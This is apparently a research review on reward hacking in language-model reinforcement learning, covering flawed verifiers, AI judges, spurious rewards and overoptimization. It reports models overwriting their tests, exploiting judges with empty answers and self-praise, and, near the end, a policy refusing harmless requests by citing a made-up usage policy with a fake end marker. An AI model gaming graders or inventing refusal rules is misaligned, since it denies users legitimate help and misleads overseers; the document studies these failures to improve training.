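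In the simplest case, there are three possible answers, one of each kind, and reinforcing one doesn't affect the logits of the others. The leakage is then −1 and the hack bias is $2q$, so the errors gain ground only if $q$ is above one half. With grader 1 in the opening example, $q$ is under 2% for model A and 57% for model B. If each kind of answer behaved like a single answer, training on this grader would eliminate the confident errors from model A and make them dominant in model B. Real answers share features, which can move the threshold in either direction. If leakage is positive, errors can gain ground from any starting share.

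Accuracy can rise even as a growing share of accepted answers is wrong, because the verifier may also be accepting more answers overall. It falls only when the growing share of errors outweighs the increase in accepted answers. In a simulation by Moya and colleagues, accuracy kept rising when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and fell throughout when half were wrong.

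They also tested a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on replacing the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that had those two right and the earlier ones wrong. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of correct answers and copied hints, plus some answers that the verifier would reject. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. This setup made cheating unusually easy. The verifier's verdicts couldn't have revealed the problem, but a modified training method reached 95.2% accuracy using correctness labels for a quarter of the accepted answers.

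### Natural verifiers and AI judges

The experiments above used errors that researchers had planted. In a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi find a similar pattern with verifiers that were imperfect to begin with: an error's harm depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the model can find and reproduce it. They warn that the evidence is narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Several of the central results also rest on a single random seed or on one pairing of a model and a judge.

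Some natural errors are nearly harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines training on MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises whose tests miss many bugs. Gupta and Joshi report that the weak tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points but hardly changed accuracy on other problems, and that the false positives didn't become more common over 800 steps. They attribute this to the errors being tied to particular exercises, so the model had no trick it could reuse.

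Chance can also decide whether a model exploits an error. In another study they cite, researchers trained a model ten times on mathematics problems with the same pass-or-fail AI judge, changing only the random seed. Five runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted, and the habit became established within about 170 steps. A developer who tested the judge in a single run would have had an even chance of missing the problem. In a third study, models could overwrite the tests that graded them, but only two of eight learned to do so without first seeing examples.

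*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier for AI agents that use simulated phone apps. A model exploited the first version during reinforcement learning, so the developers added checks to prevent the exploit. On 450 hand-labeled runs, 99% of the runs that the revised verifier accepted were correct. But the set of runs was fixed, so this result doesn't rule out that a model trained against the revised verifier might find new exploits.

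In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave an AI judge artificial biases to learn when a model would discover them. They trained Qwen3-4B on either general instructions or medical questions. In each run, the model earned a bonus for one irrelevant feature: certain words, a particular tone, praise of its own answer or a specific format. It exploited the bias in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478, and never found it in the other two.

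Whether the model exploited a bias depended on the prompts. It exploited the bonus for tone by step 68 on medical questions but never on general instructions. It began exploiting the bonus for format at step 301 on general instructions but never did so on medical questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the features it missed were too rare in its answers to those prompts.

Of the biases the model found, those associated with good answers emerged sooner. On both kinds of prompt, self-praise had the weakest association with good answers, took the longest to emerge and did the most damage. After training with the unbiased judge, the model scored 33.3 on an instruction-following test and 47.4 on a medical test. After training with the judge that rewarded self-praise, it scored 23.7 and 36.1. This fits the arithmetic experiments, where triggers associated with wrong answers were less likely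 to spread when rare but did more harm when they took over. However, each setting had only one main run.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied flaws that AI judges already had. They tested 14 known kinds of empty or meaningless answer that a judge can mistakenly accept as correct. For each kind, they multiplied how often the starting policy produced it by how often the judge accepted it. Multiplying that product by the number of answers sampled in a training step gives the *exposure*, the expected number of false rewards per step.

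The model they trained, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never gave such answers. Only 19 of its 174,760 sampled answers fell into any of the 14 kinds, and it didn't exploit the judge in any of three runs without special preparation. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it to produce each kind at one of three rates. They made three versions that differed in which kinds were common, to train different starting policies against the same judge.

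The model exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. The flaw it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate from the judge in only six. In six further runs, the researchers planted just two kinds of bad answer, chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors would rank them differently. Exposure predicted the first exploit in all six.

A more accurate verifier sometimes led to more exploitation. One verifier was 97.9% accurate on the model's own answers, but it led to exploitation in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was fine-tuned from was 93.3% accurate and led to exploitation in one of three runs.

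All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. Early in training, the judges that could be fooled accepted about 20% of answers to these problems, compared with more than 60% for easy ones. Because GRPO gives larger advantages to rarer successes, a false reward on a hard problem had about 2.6 times the effect of one on an easy problem. The hard and easy problems came partly from different datasets, so difficulty may not be the only reason.

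These results come from one small model. The researchers also deliberately made bad answers more common, in most runs by replacing about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Exposure describes only the starting policy, and in some runs the model later switched from the kind of bad answer it had exploited first to another kind that the judge accepted more often.

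## What happens when one reward trains different model families

Lyu and colleagues deliberately gave one small model different habits, but models from different developers already have different habits because their training data differ. A *family* is a group of related models, such as Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama or the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo. A *lineage* is a narrower group of models that descend from one another through further training.

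Two experiments described earlier used the same reward models to train different model families. In one, the ranking of four reward models differed across Pythia and Llama policies. In the other, the reward model that trained OLMo best out of 13 was the worst for two Llama models and a Qwen model. The best reward model can therefore depend on the model being trained, but these results don't establish whether a developer should look for a grader related to the policy or avoid one.

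### RewardBench 2 and the cost of a mismatched reward model

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions from real users, which reward models are less likely to have seen. Most items pair one good answer with three bad ones, which lowers the score for random guessing to 25%. The six domains are factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties.

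The ties domain covers questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. Otherwise, training might push a model toward "red" over "green" more strongly than toward correct answers over wrong ones.

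Leading reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original benchmark. To see whether the new scores predict anything useful, Malik and colleagues generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, using Tulu 3 8B SFT, an instruction-tuned model that hasn't yet had reinforcement learning. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest for each prompt. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the answers it selected was 0.87.

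The correlation comes from a single model, chosen because it was fairly weak. Stronger models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, gave so many correct answers that the choice of reward model made less difference. The benchmark may therefore be less informative about best-of-N for those models.

Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), an older relative of GRPO. The table gives average scores, and its PPO column covers nine tests. The Tulu model scored 54.1 on those tests before training.

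| Starting model and preference data of the reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, data including Tulu's own preference set | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but poor reward models | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu, only a different preference set | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

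The three reward models built on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and made the best picks, but training with them raised the policy's score by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. The nine reward models in the first row raised it by 5.4 to 6.6 points. Within that row, benchmark scores hardly mattered. The best result came from a reward model that scored 55.6 on the benchmark, and one that scored 49.8 did almost as well.

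Differences in training data don't explain the gap. Two Tulu-based reward models and one Llama-based one used the same preference set, learning rate and number of passes through the data. Policies trained with the Tulu-based reward models scored 59.5 and 60.3, while the policy trained with the Llama-based one scored 56.4. Among reward models trained on both preference sets, a Tulu-based one produced a policy that scored 60.4, and two Llama-based ones produced policies that scored 54.5 and 55.8.

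A developer would not have seen the problem on other benchmarks either. On the original RewardBench, the Llama-based reward models scored between 88.6 and 89.3, higher than any of the nine good Tulu-based ones.

Malik and colleagues attribute the gap to a mismatch between the reward model and the policy, but their experiment doesn't identify the mechanism. In best-of-N selection, the Llama-based reward models chose well among the Tulu model's initial answers, at least on the test prompts, so inaccurate scoring at the start of training probably didn't cause the gap. Best-of-N ignores how far apart the scores are and leaves the policy unchanged, so the problem could lie in the size of the score differences, or in answers that appear only after training has changed the policy.

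The KL penalty could also contribute. If a reward model's raw scores spread more widely, the same penalty restrains the policy less. Malik and colleagues repeated the mismatched runs with a weaker penalty and the gap remained, so too much restraint is an unlikely cause, but too little is still possible. PPO also trains a second network to predict rewards. InstructGPT's developers initialized that network from the reward model, and in a similar setup a mismatched reward model could also make these predictions worse.

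The result is narrower than the phrase "different lineage" suggests. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in later training. Malik and colleagues excluded reward models whose tokenizers differ from Tulu's, including those built on Qwen, from the PPO runs. They also trained only one policy. In the earlier experiment, the best reward model for OLMo came from an unrelated family, InternLM, so good training doesn't require a close relationship between the reward model and the policy.

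Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model rather than download the reward model itself. Their data support this advice for Tulu. Following it requires training another reward model for each lineage, which takes about 64 GPU-hours per pass through the data at this size.

### Rewards that carry no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained ten models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families with the same reward rules. They used GRPO on mathematics problems and replaced the usual check for correct answers with progressively worse rewards. The table shows how much Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from a starting score of 49.4%.

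| Which answers earn a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers that match the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Answers that match a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Answers chosen by a coin flip | 21.4 |
| Answers that put something in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct ones. The Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random, wrong-label and format rewards. The OLMo models improved substantially only when correct answers earned the reward. Shao and colleagues also tested two published training methods that use very little supervision. Both worked on Qwen models and, with few exceptions, failed on the others.

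A random reward has a J of zero, so training should have had no effect on average. Researchers have proposed three explanations for the gains.

#### Clipping

GRPO usually makes several updates from each batch of answers. To keep these from going too far, it *clips* them: once the probability of a token in a rewarded answer has risen by a set fraction $\varepsilon$, that token stops contributing to the update. The largest increase is then

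$$\pi_{\text{new}} - \pi_{\text{old}} \le \varepsilon\, \pi_{\text{old}}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token's probability can rise from 50% to 60% before clipping begins, but only from 1% to 1.2%. Shao and colleagues argue that this asymmetry strengthens whatever the model already tends to do.

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers to mathematics problems, even though it couldn't run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. When Shao and colleagues disabled clipping, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, though individual runs improved or worsened by chance.

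The same habit of writing code hurts other models. OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in 98% of its answers. Only 21% of those answers were right, compared with 40% of its answers without code. Rewarding the model for format alone made it worse. When the rule also withheld the reward from any answer with code, the model gained 8.9 points. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that extra condition removed the benefit of the format reward.

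The shift to code probably explains only part of the gain. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, raising the share of answers with code from 65% to 95.6% would have lifted the overall score to about 59.5%, and that rise is less than half of the actual 21.4-point increase. Spurious rewards also helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle in *Mirage or Method?* (2025), although the model almost never wrote code before or after training.

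In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute that clipping can steer a model toward better answers. They derive limits on clipping's effect under random rewards and conclude that the effect is too small to provide a useful signal. In their analysis, clipping makes the model's output less varied, which doesn't by itself make it more accurate. The 2025 version of *Spurious Rewards* left the exact mechanism to future work, but in a 2026 revision Shao and colleagues present clipping as the explanation.

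#### Contamination

MATH-500 is older than the Qwen2.5 models, which may have seen its problems in pretraining. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which researchers gave models the first 60% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly completed 54.6% of the problems, and Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8%. On a fresh benchmark from the same study, only correct rewards gave stable improvement.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random, format and wrong-answer rewards switch Qwen2.5 from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. The results on AIME 2025, which took place after every tested model's cutoff, fit this explanation. Spurious and weak rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score there by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

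#### What the model can already do

Chen and colleagues report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen developers, as well as in Qwen-Math. They conclude that contamination can't be the whole explanation, and propose that the benefit depends on how capable the model already is. But they cite experiments by other researchers in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm.

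*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the training problems with random tokens and trained a checkpoint of OLMo-2 on them with random rewards. When an instruction to solve a mathematics problem accompanied the tokens, accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, the outcome was sharply different. The model can't have learned to solve problems from meaningless text, so training must have strengthened a way of answering that the instruction already brought out. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

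In a related test, two checkpoints received the same answers and random rewards, and one changed more than the other. This weakens the idea that the OLMo family is immune to spurious rewards. The training stage and the prompt can affect how a model responds to these rewards as much as which developer made it.

The size of the original effect is also in doubt. *Spurious Rewards*, a summary on the research blog of the chip company Graphcore, notes that critics put Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score before training at 64.3%, about 15 points above the published baseline. If the scores after training stayed the same, the gain from random rewards would shrink from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the gain from correct ones from 29.1 to 14.2. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training should at least beat what a better prompt alone can achieve. Shao and colleagues' own data support this objection, because making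 the untrained model begin its answers with a sentence about using Python raised its score to 64.4%.

These explanations could all be true, and the experiments differ too much in prompts, models and settings to show how much each contributes to the gain. Under every explanation, the gain comes from something the model had before training. A developer who tests a new grader only on Qwen2.5-Math-7B could therefore credit the grader with an improvement that random rewards would also have produced.

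### Noise and hacking across families

Families also differ in how well they tolerate a grader that is informative but often wrong. In the reward-flipping study described earlier, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with fewer flipped rewards than Qwen2.5-7B tolerated. The Qwen model's tolerance probably wasn't just the random-reward effect, because it failed to learn when half of the rewards were flipped.

In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, random false negatives also hurt OLMo3-7B far more than Qwen3-1.7B-Base, though the two models differ in size as well as family. Noise may also damage abilities outside the training task. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a science test, fell from 73.9 to 43.9 after training with uncorrected verifier errors.

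*Countdown-Code* (2026), by Khalifa and colleagues, offers a clear comparison of hacking across models that could overwrite their tests. The researchers first trained six models to imitate worked examples, 1.2% of which contained this kind of cheating. Two models, both Qwen, began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. The others, including Llama-3.1-8B, cheated little or not at all.

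A developer could not have predicted this from the examples alone, since all six models saw the same ones. The developer would have had to sample from each model to see how often it had picked up the habit, and might still have missed a rare one. Six models are too few to show that Qwen models in general are more prone to cheating. Another study tested 13 leading models on the same set of tool-use tasks, without training them, and found that they exploited the graders at rates from 0% to 22.3%. Models can therefore differ widely before a developer trains them further.

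### When the grader is too much like the model

Malik and colleagues' results support using a reward model from the policy's own lineage, but research on AI judges points to a danger in doing so. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models such as GPT-4 can often tell their own text from other text. Fine-tuning that made a model better at this also made it favor its own text more.

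Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended the finding from a judge's own answers to those of similar models. They measured similarity by how often two models choose the same answer, including the same wrong answer, and corrected for the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{chance}}}{1 - c_{\text{chance}}}$$

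Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would agree about 81% of the time. If they actually agree 90% of the time, $\kappa$ is about 0.46, so they share many more mistakes than chance would produce. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. They also found that the mistakes of more capable models are becoming more alike.

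Using several judges helps less than it seems if they make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading judges was worth only about two independent votes. A standard formula for averaging correlated measurements shows what this implies. If the errors of any two of $n$ judges have a correlation of $\rho$, then

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

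Nine judges are equivalent to two independent ones if the correlation between their errors, $\rho$, is about 0.44. At that correlation, an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only about 2.3 independent ones. Statistical methods that allow for correlated errors closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting in Kohli's study, but a different method beat majority voting on most benchmarks in another study. Neither study used its panel to train a model.

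Judges from many model families share some weaknesses, though to different degrees, so choosing a judge from another family doesn't guarantee different blind spots. When given single symbols or stock opening phrases instead of an answer, Llama-3-70B accepted them 80.6% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, and GPT-4o 14.6%. In another test, phrases that a model might realistically add to an answer fooled Llama-based judges 27.5% to 58% of the time, and judges based on Qwen or Gemma at most 23% of the time.

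In the extreme case, the reward comes from the model being trained. One such method rewards answers that match the majority vote among the model's own answers. At the start of one run, 92% of the rewards were correct even though only 37% of the majority answers were. When the majority answer was wrong, other wrong answers usually differed from it and so correctly received no reward. But if the model usually makes the same mistake, the vote will reward that mistake. Gupta and Joshi report that self-generated rewards can help on small sets of problems but eventually collapse in longer training on large ones.

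Another cited experiment used the model's own errors as wrong reference answers, to imitate the mistakes of a judge with the same blind spots. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the reference answers were wrong in this way and by 9.8 points when all of them were. A correction designed for random errors failed even with the true error rates.

### Shared weights and shared mistakes

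These findings don't conflict if a grader can be related to the policy in more than one way. Malik and colleagues varied the model from which the reward model started, but the reward model learned which answers were good from preference data. The Tulu preference set consists of GPT-4o's judgments of answers from many models, so a reward model trained on it could come from the same family as the policy while learning from a judge outside that family. An AI judge without such training relies on its own knowledge, so it's more likely to miss the mistakes of a policy that learned the same things.

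Goel and colleagues' training experiments fit this distinction. They trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, and the gains were larger when the two models had learned different things. Labels from a dissimilar model can contain information that the policy lacks, whichever model the reward model starts from.

Self-preference can also distort a comparison between models without distorting training. Suppose a judge adds 0.2 to the score of any answer in its own family's style. If all eight answers in a group have that style, the average also rises by 0.2, so every advantage stays the same. If only two have it, the average rises by 0.05, so the advantages of those two rise by 0.15 and the advantages of the other six fall by 0.05, whatever the answers' quality. The policy then learns to imitate the judge's style.

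This kind of bias could therefore do more harm when the policy and the judge come from different families, since only some of the policy's outputs will match the judge's style. It might contribute to the poor results with Llama-based reward models, though nobody has tested this. By contrast, shared mistakes do the most harm when the policy often makes an error that the judge scores as correct, because training then repeatedly rewards the error.

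A developer could try to avoid both problems by starting the reward model from the policy's own lineage and taking the preference labels from people or unrelated models. Malik and colleagues came close to this in their best runs, but they didn't compare those runs with any that used labels from the policy's own family. Varying the starting model and the label source separately would show how much each matters.

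## How an AI judge's accuracy changes as the model trains

Training changes a policy's answers, so an AI judge tested on the initial policy will be grading different answers a few hundred steps later. Because the judge's scores drive this change, answers it overrates become more likely, along with those it rightly scores highly.

Suppose a policy gives good answers 49% of the time, plainly bad ones 50% of the time and deceptive bad ones 1% of the time. A judge scores them 0.8, 0.3 and 1.0, so it badly misjudges only 1% of answers. Weighting the initial probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, as the exact optimum of KL-penalized training does, gives these policies:

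| Policy | Good | Plainly bad | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 49% | 50% | 1% |
| Optimum with $\beta = 0.1$ | 86% | 1% | 13% |
| Optimum with $\beta = 0.05$ | 47% | 0% | 53% |

The judge scores any given answer the same way throughout training, but the share of answers it badly misjudges rises from 1% to 53%. With the stronger KL penalty, the policy improves a lot, and with the weaker one, it ends up slightly worse than it began.

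*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that a reward model should be judged by its errors weighted in proportion to $\exp(\text{score}/\beta)$, not by its average error on the initial policy's answers. With $\beta = 0.1$, a mistake on an answer scored 1.0 counts about 1,100 times as much as a mistake on an answer scored 0.3.

### Overoptimization

Researchers call it *overoptimization* when further training on a proxy lowers the true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it with a large reward model standing in for human raters. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, and then optimized policies against those. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the true reward followed

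$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. For best-of-N, the true reward peaks at $d = a/2b$ and then falls. Larger reward models and more preference data led to better results. A KL penalty only had the effect of stopping earlier, since it didn't raise the true reward at a given distance from the initial policy.

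Normally distributed noise in the scores wouldn't explain the fall. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, a higher proxy score still means a higher true reward on average, though the increase is smaller than the score suggests. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise wasn't normally distributed or something other than noise caused the fall.

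Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy can usefully move for a given amount of preference data. In their model, the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain in true reward satisfies

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

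where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If $p$ is 1, then 1,000 comparisons support a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations and 100,000 comparisons at most 4.9. The corresponding limits on useful KL divergence are 7.6 and 12.2, so a hundred times as much data allows only 60% more movement.

In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, this square-root-of-a-logarithm form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-N and a reweighting of the initial policy's answers, so their experiments don't cover reinforcement learning, where the policy can reach answers the initial policy would almost never give. But they suggest that a reward model's test result should be reported with the distance from the initial policy over which it holds.

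### Stronger models make less obvious mistakes

A judge can also get worse at catching errors as the policy improves, even if the policy does not exploit it. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge one another's solutions without seeing the correct answers. Most judges reliably recognized correct solutions from any solver, but their ability to catch wrong ones dropped sharply as the solver got stronger. In this study, Qwen2.5-72B, the verifier mentioned earlier, rejected 68% of wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B.

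The researchers compared the models on problems that every one of them sometimes got wrong, so the drop in the judge's accuracy doesn't just reflect stronger models failing on harder problems. Weaker models often contradicted themselves or made other surface errors. A separate AI judge found these errors less often in stronger models' work. A strong model might overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so the solution looks sound.

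A judge's overall accuracy can rise even as it gets worse at catching errors. Suppose a judge accepts every correct solution. If the model is right 40% of the time and the judge catches 68% of its errors, the judge's accuracy is 81%. If the model improves to 90% correct and the judge catches only 17% of its errors, accuracy rises to 92%, but $J$, the gap between the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers, falls from 0.68 to 0.17.

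A larger judge may not help much. When Zhou and colleagues used judges to filter solutions from strong models, GPT-4o was only slightly more useful than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

Harder problems cause the opposite mistake. Judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so they reject correct solutions when their own attempt is wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that judges rejected 49.0% of correct solutions to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A developer who moves a model on to harder problems as it improves could therefore see both error rates rise.

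Zhou and colleagues compared separate models, whose mistakes may differ more than those of two checkpoints from one training run. Gupta and Joshi cite one case from within a run, in which a reward model that scored individual reasoning steps became less accurate as reinforcement learning went on.

### Wrong credits in rubric training

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) followed judges through whole training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. Either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B marked each answer against a rubric. A panel of three stronger models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers but had no influence on training.

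Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the rubric items the policy had newly earned credit for. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it.

| Training judge and subject | Agreement with panel before training | Wrong share of new credits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medical | 82.9% | 39% rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 63% rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medical | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
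| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The agreement figures come from the initial policy's own answers, so the judges were already tested on the right model. This test identified the better judge but gave little indication of how badly training with the other one would go. The two columns measure different things, since new credits are only a small, selected part of all verdicts. In the initial test on medical questions, GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit in only 10.3% of its verdicts.

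The errors also affected results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the GPT-4o-mini medical run on policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of wrong credits rose by about the same amount.

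As the model trained, the judges made more errors, but the types of error stayed the same. The judges wrongly gave credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, implied something it had to state, or was on the right topic but missed the specific point. Each type accounted for roughly a third of the wrong credits, and the proportions barely changed over time or between judges. A developer could therefore have found the judges' main weaknesses in an early test, but that test would have understated how often they would cause errors later in training.

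GPT-4o-mini's own scores couldn't be used to detect when the panel's scores peaked, because they kept rising until the end of training or close to it. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign in the policy. At each checkpoint, they sampled answers with the rubric in the prompt, then compared how likely the policy was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric. In all four runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores.

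A judge can also apply a rubric correctly while the policy gets worse, and no test of agreement on rubric items would reveal the decline. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the initial model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, so the policy wrote longer answers that were more complete but less accurate and less relevant.

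The study had one run per setting. The panel could make the same mistakes as the training judges, although its members agreed with medical and science experts about as well as human graders agree with one another.

### Judges that reason and judges that only answer

An AI judge can write out its reasoning before giving a verdict or give the verdict alone. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compares the two for creative writing. Its reference judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on pairs of Reddit stories to predict which got more votes. The reference judge then labeled pairs of human-written stories for training smaller Qwen3 judges.

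On held-out pairs of human-written stories, reasoning judges agreed with the reference more often than answer-only judges did at every size. The researchers then used the judges to train policies with online direct preference optimization, in which the judge picks the better of two new stories written by the current policy.

The table compares the policies' best results in Elo points, a rating based on wins in head-to-head comparisons decided by the reference judge. A positive figure means the policy trained with the answer-only judge did better.

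| Policy size | Judge size | Advantage of answer-only judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

Answer-only judges led to better policies in seven of the eight settings, although only five of the intervals exclude zero. The average advantage was 126 points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. The intervals reflect uncertainty in the ratings but not variation between training runs, because each setting was trained only once.

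More training could also make a reasoning judge more accurate but less useful. The researchers saved a 4-billion-parameter judge at several points in its own training and used each version to train a policy. The version with 79.2% static accuracy produced a better policy than the later version with 82.3%.

In the main run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and a reasoning judge of the same size, that judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while the reference judge's rating fell from 803 to 501. The two ratings use different scales, so only their directions can be compared. With the same reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked much earlier, at around step 130, and the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size hardly affected the KL divergence at which the true reward peaked, so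 larger policies may reach that divergence in fewer steps.

These results don't show that reasoning makes a judge worse for training, because the judges also differed in how they were trained. The researchers used reinforcement learning for the reasoning judges and trained the answer-only judges to imitate labels. The reference judge was also an answer-only Qwen3 model, and might have favored policies trained by similar judges. When a different Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the one from the answer-only side 42 times, which is too close to half to be conclusive. Highly rated policies could also produce repetitive stories. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only checkpoint had the same opening line.

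Another 2026 comparison seemed at first to favor reasoning judges. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 judges to match a larger reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, on general instructions, then used them to train policies from the Llama and Qwen families. Policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually got high scores from their own judge but falling scores from gpt-oss-120b. This happened with judges of every size, though later with larger ones.

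Some reasoning judges trained policies that the reference judge scored higher and higher, but static agreement didn't predict which judges these would be. The agreement figures below are corrected for chance and multiplied by 100.

| Judge | Agreement with reference | Reference judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell late in training |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the reference judge | 89.7 | Fell late in training |
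| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Stayed low while the training judge's scores rose |
| 4B, reasoning, first imitated the reference judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |

The researchers read the answers of the Llama policy from the last row and found that it had learned to refuse harmless requests, citing a usage policy it had made up. It then added a fake end-of-response marker and a note praising the refusal. The reference judge gave these answers high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn about this trick. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, whose verdicts on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, placed this 8-billion-parameter model above Gemini 2.5.

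A reference judge is therefore also a proxy, and its accuracy can fall sharply on answers that training produces. Liu and colleagues would have reported a success if they had relied on scores alone.

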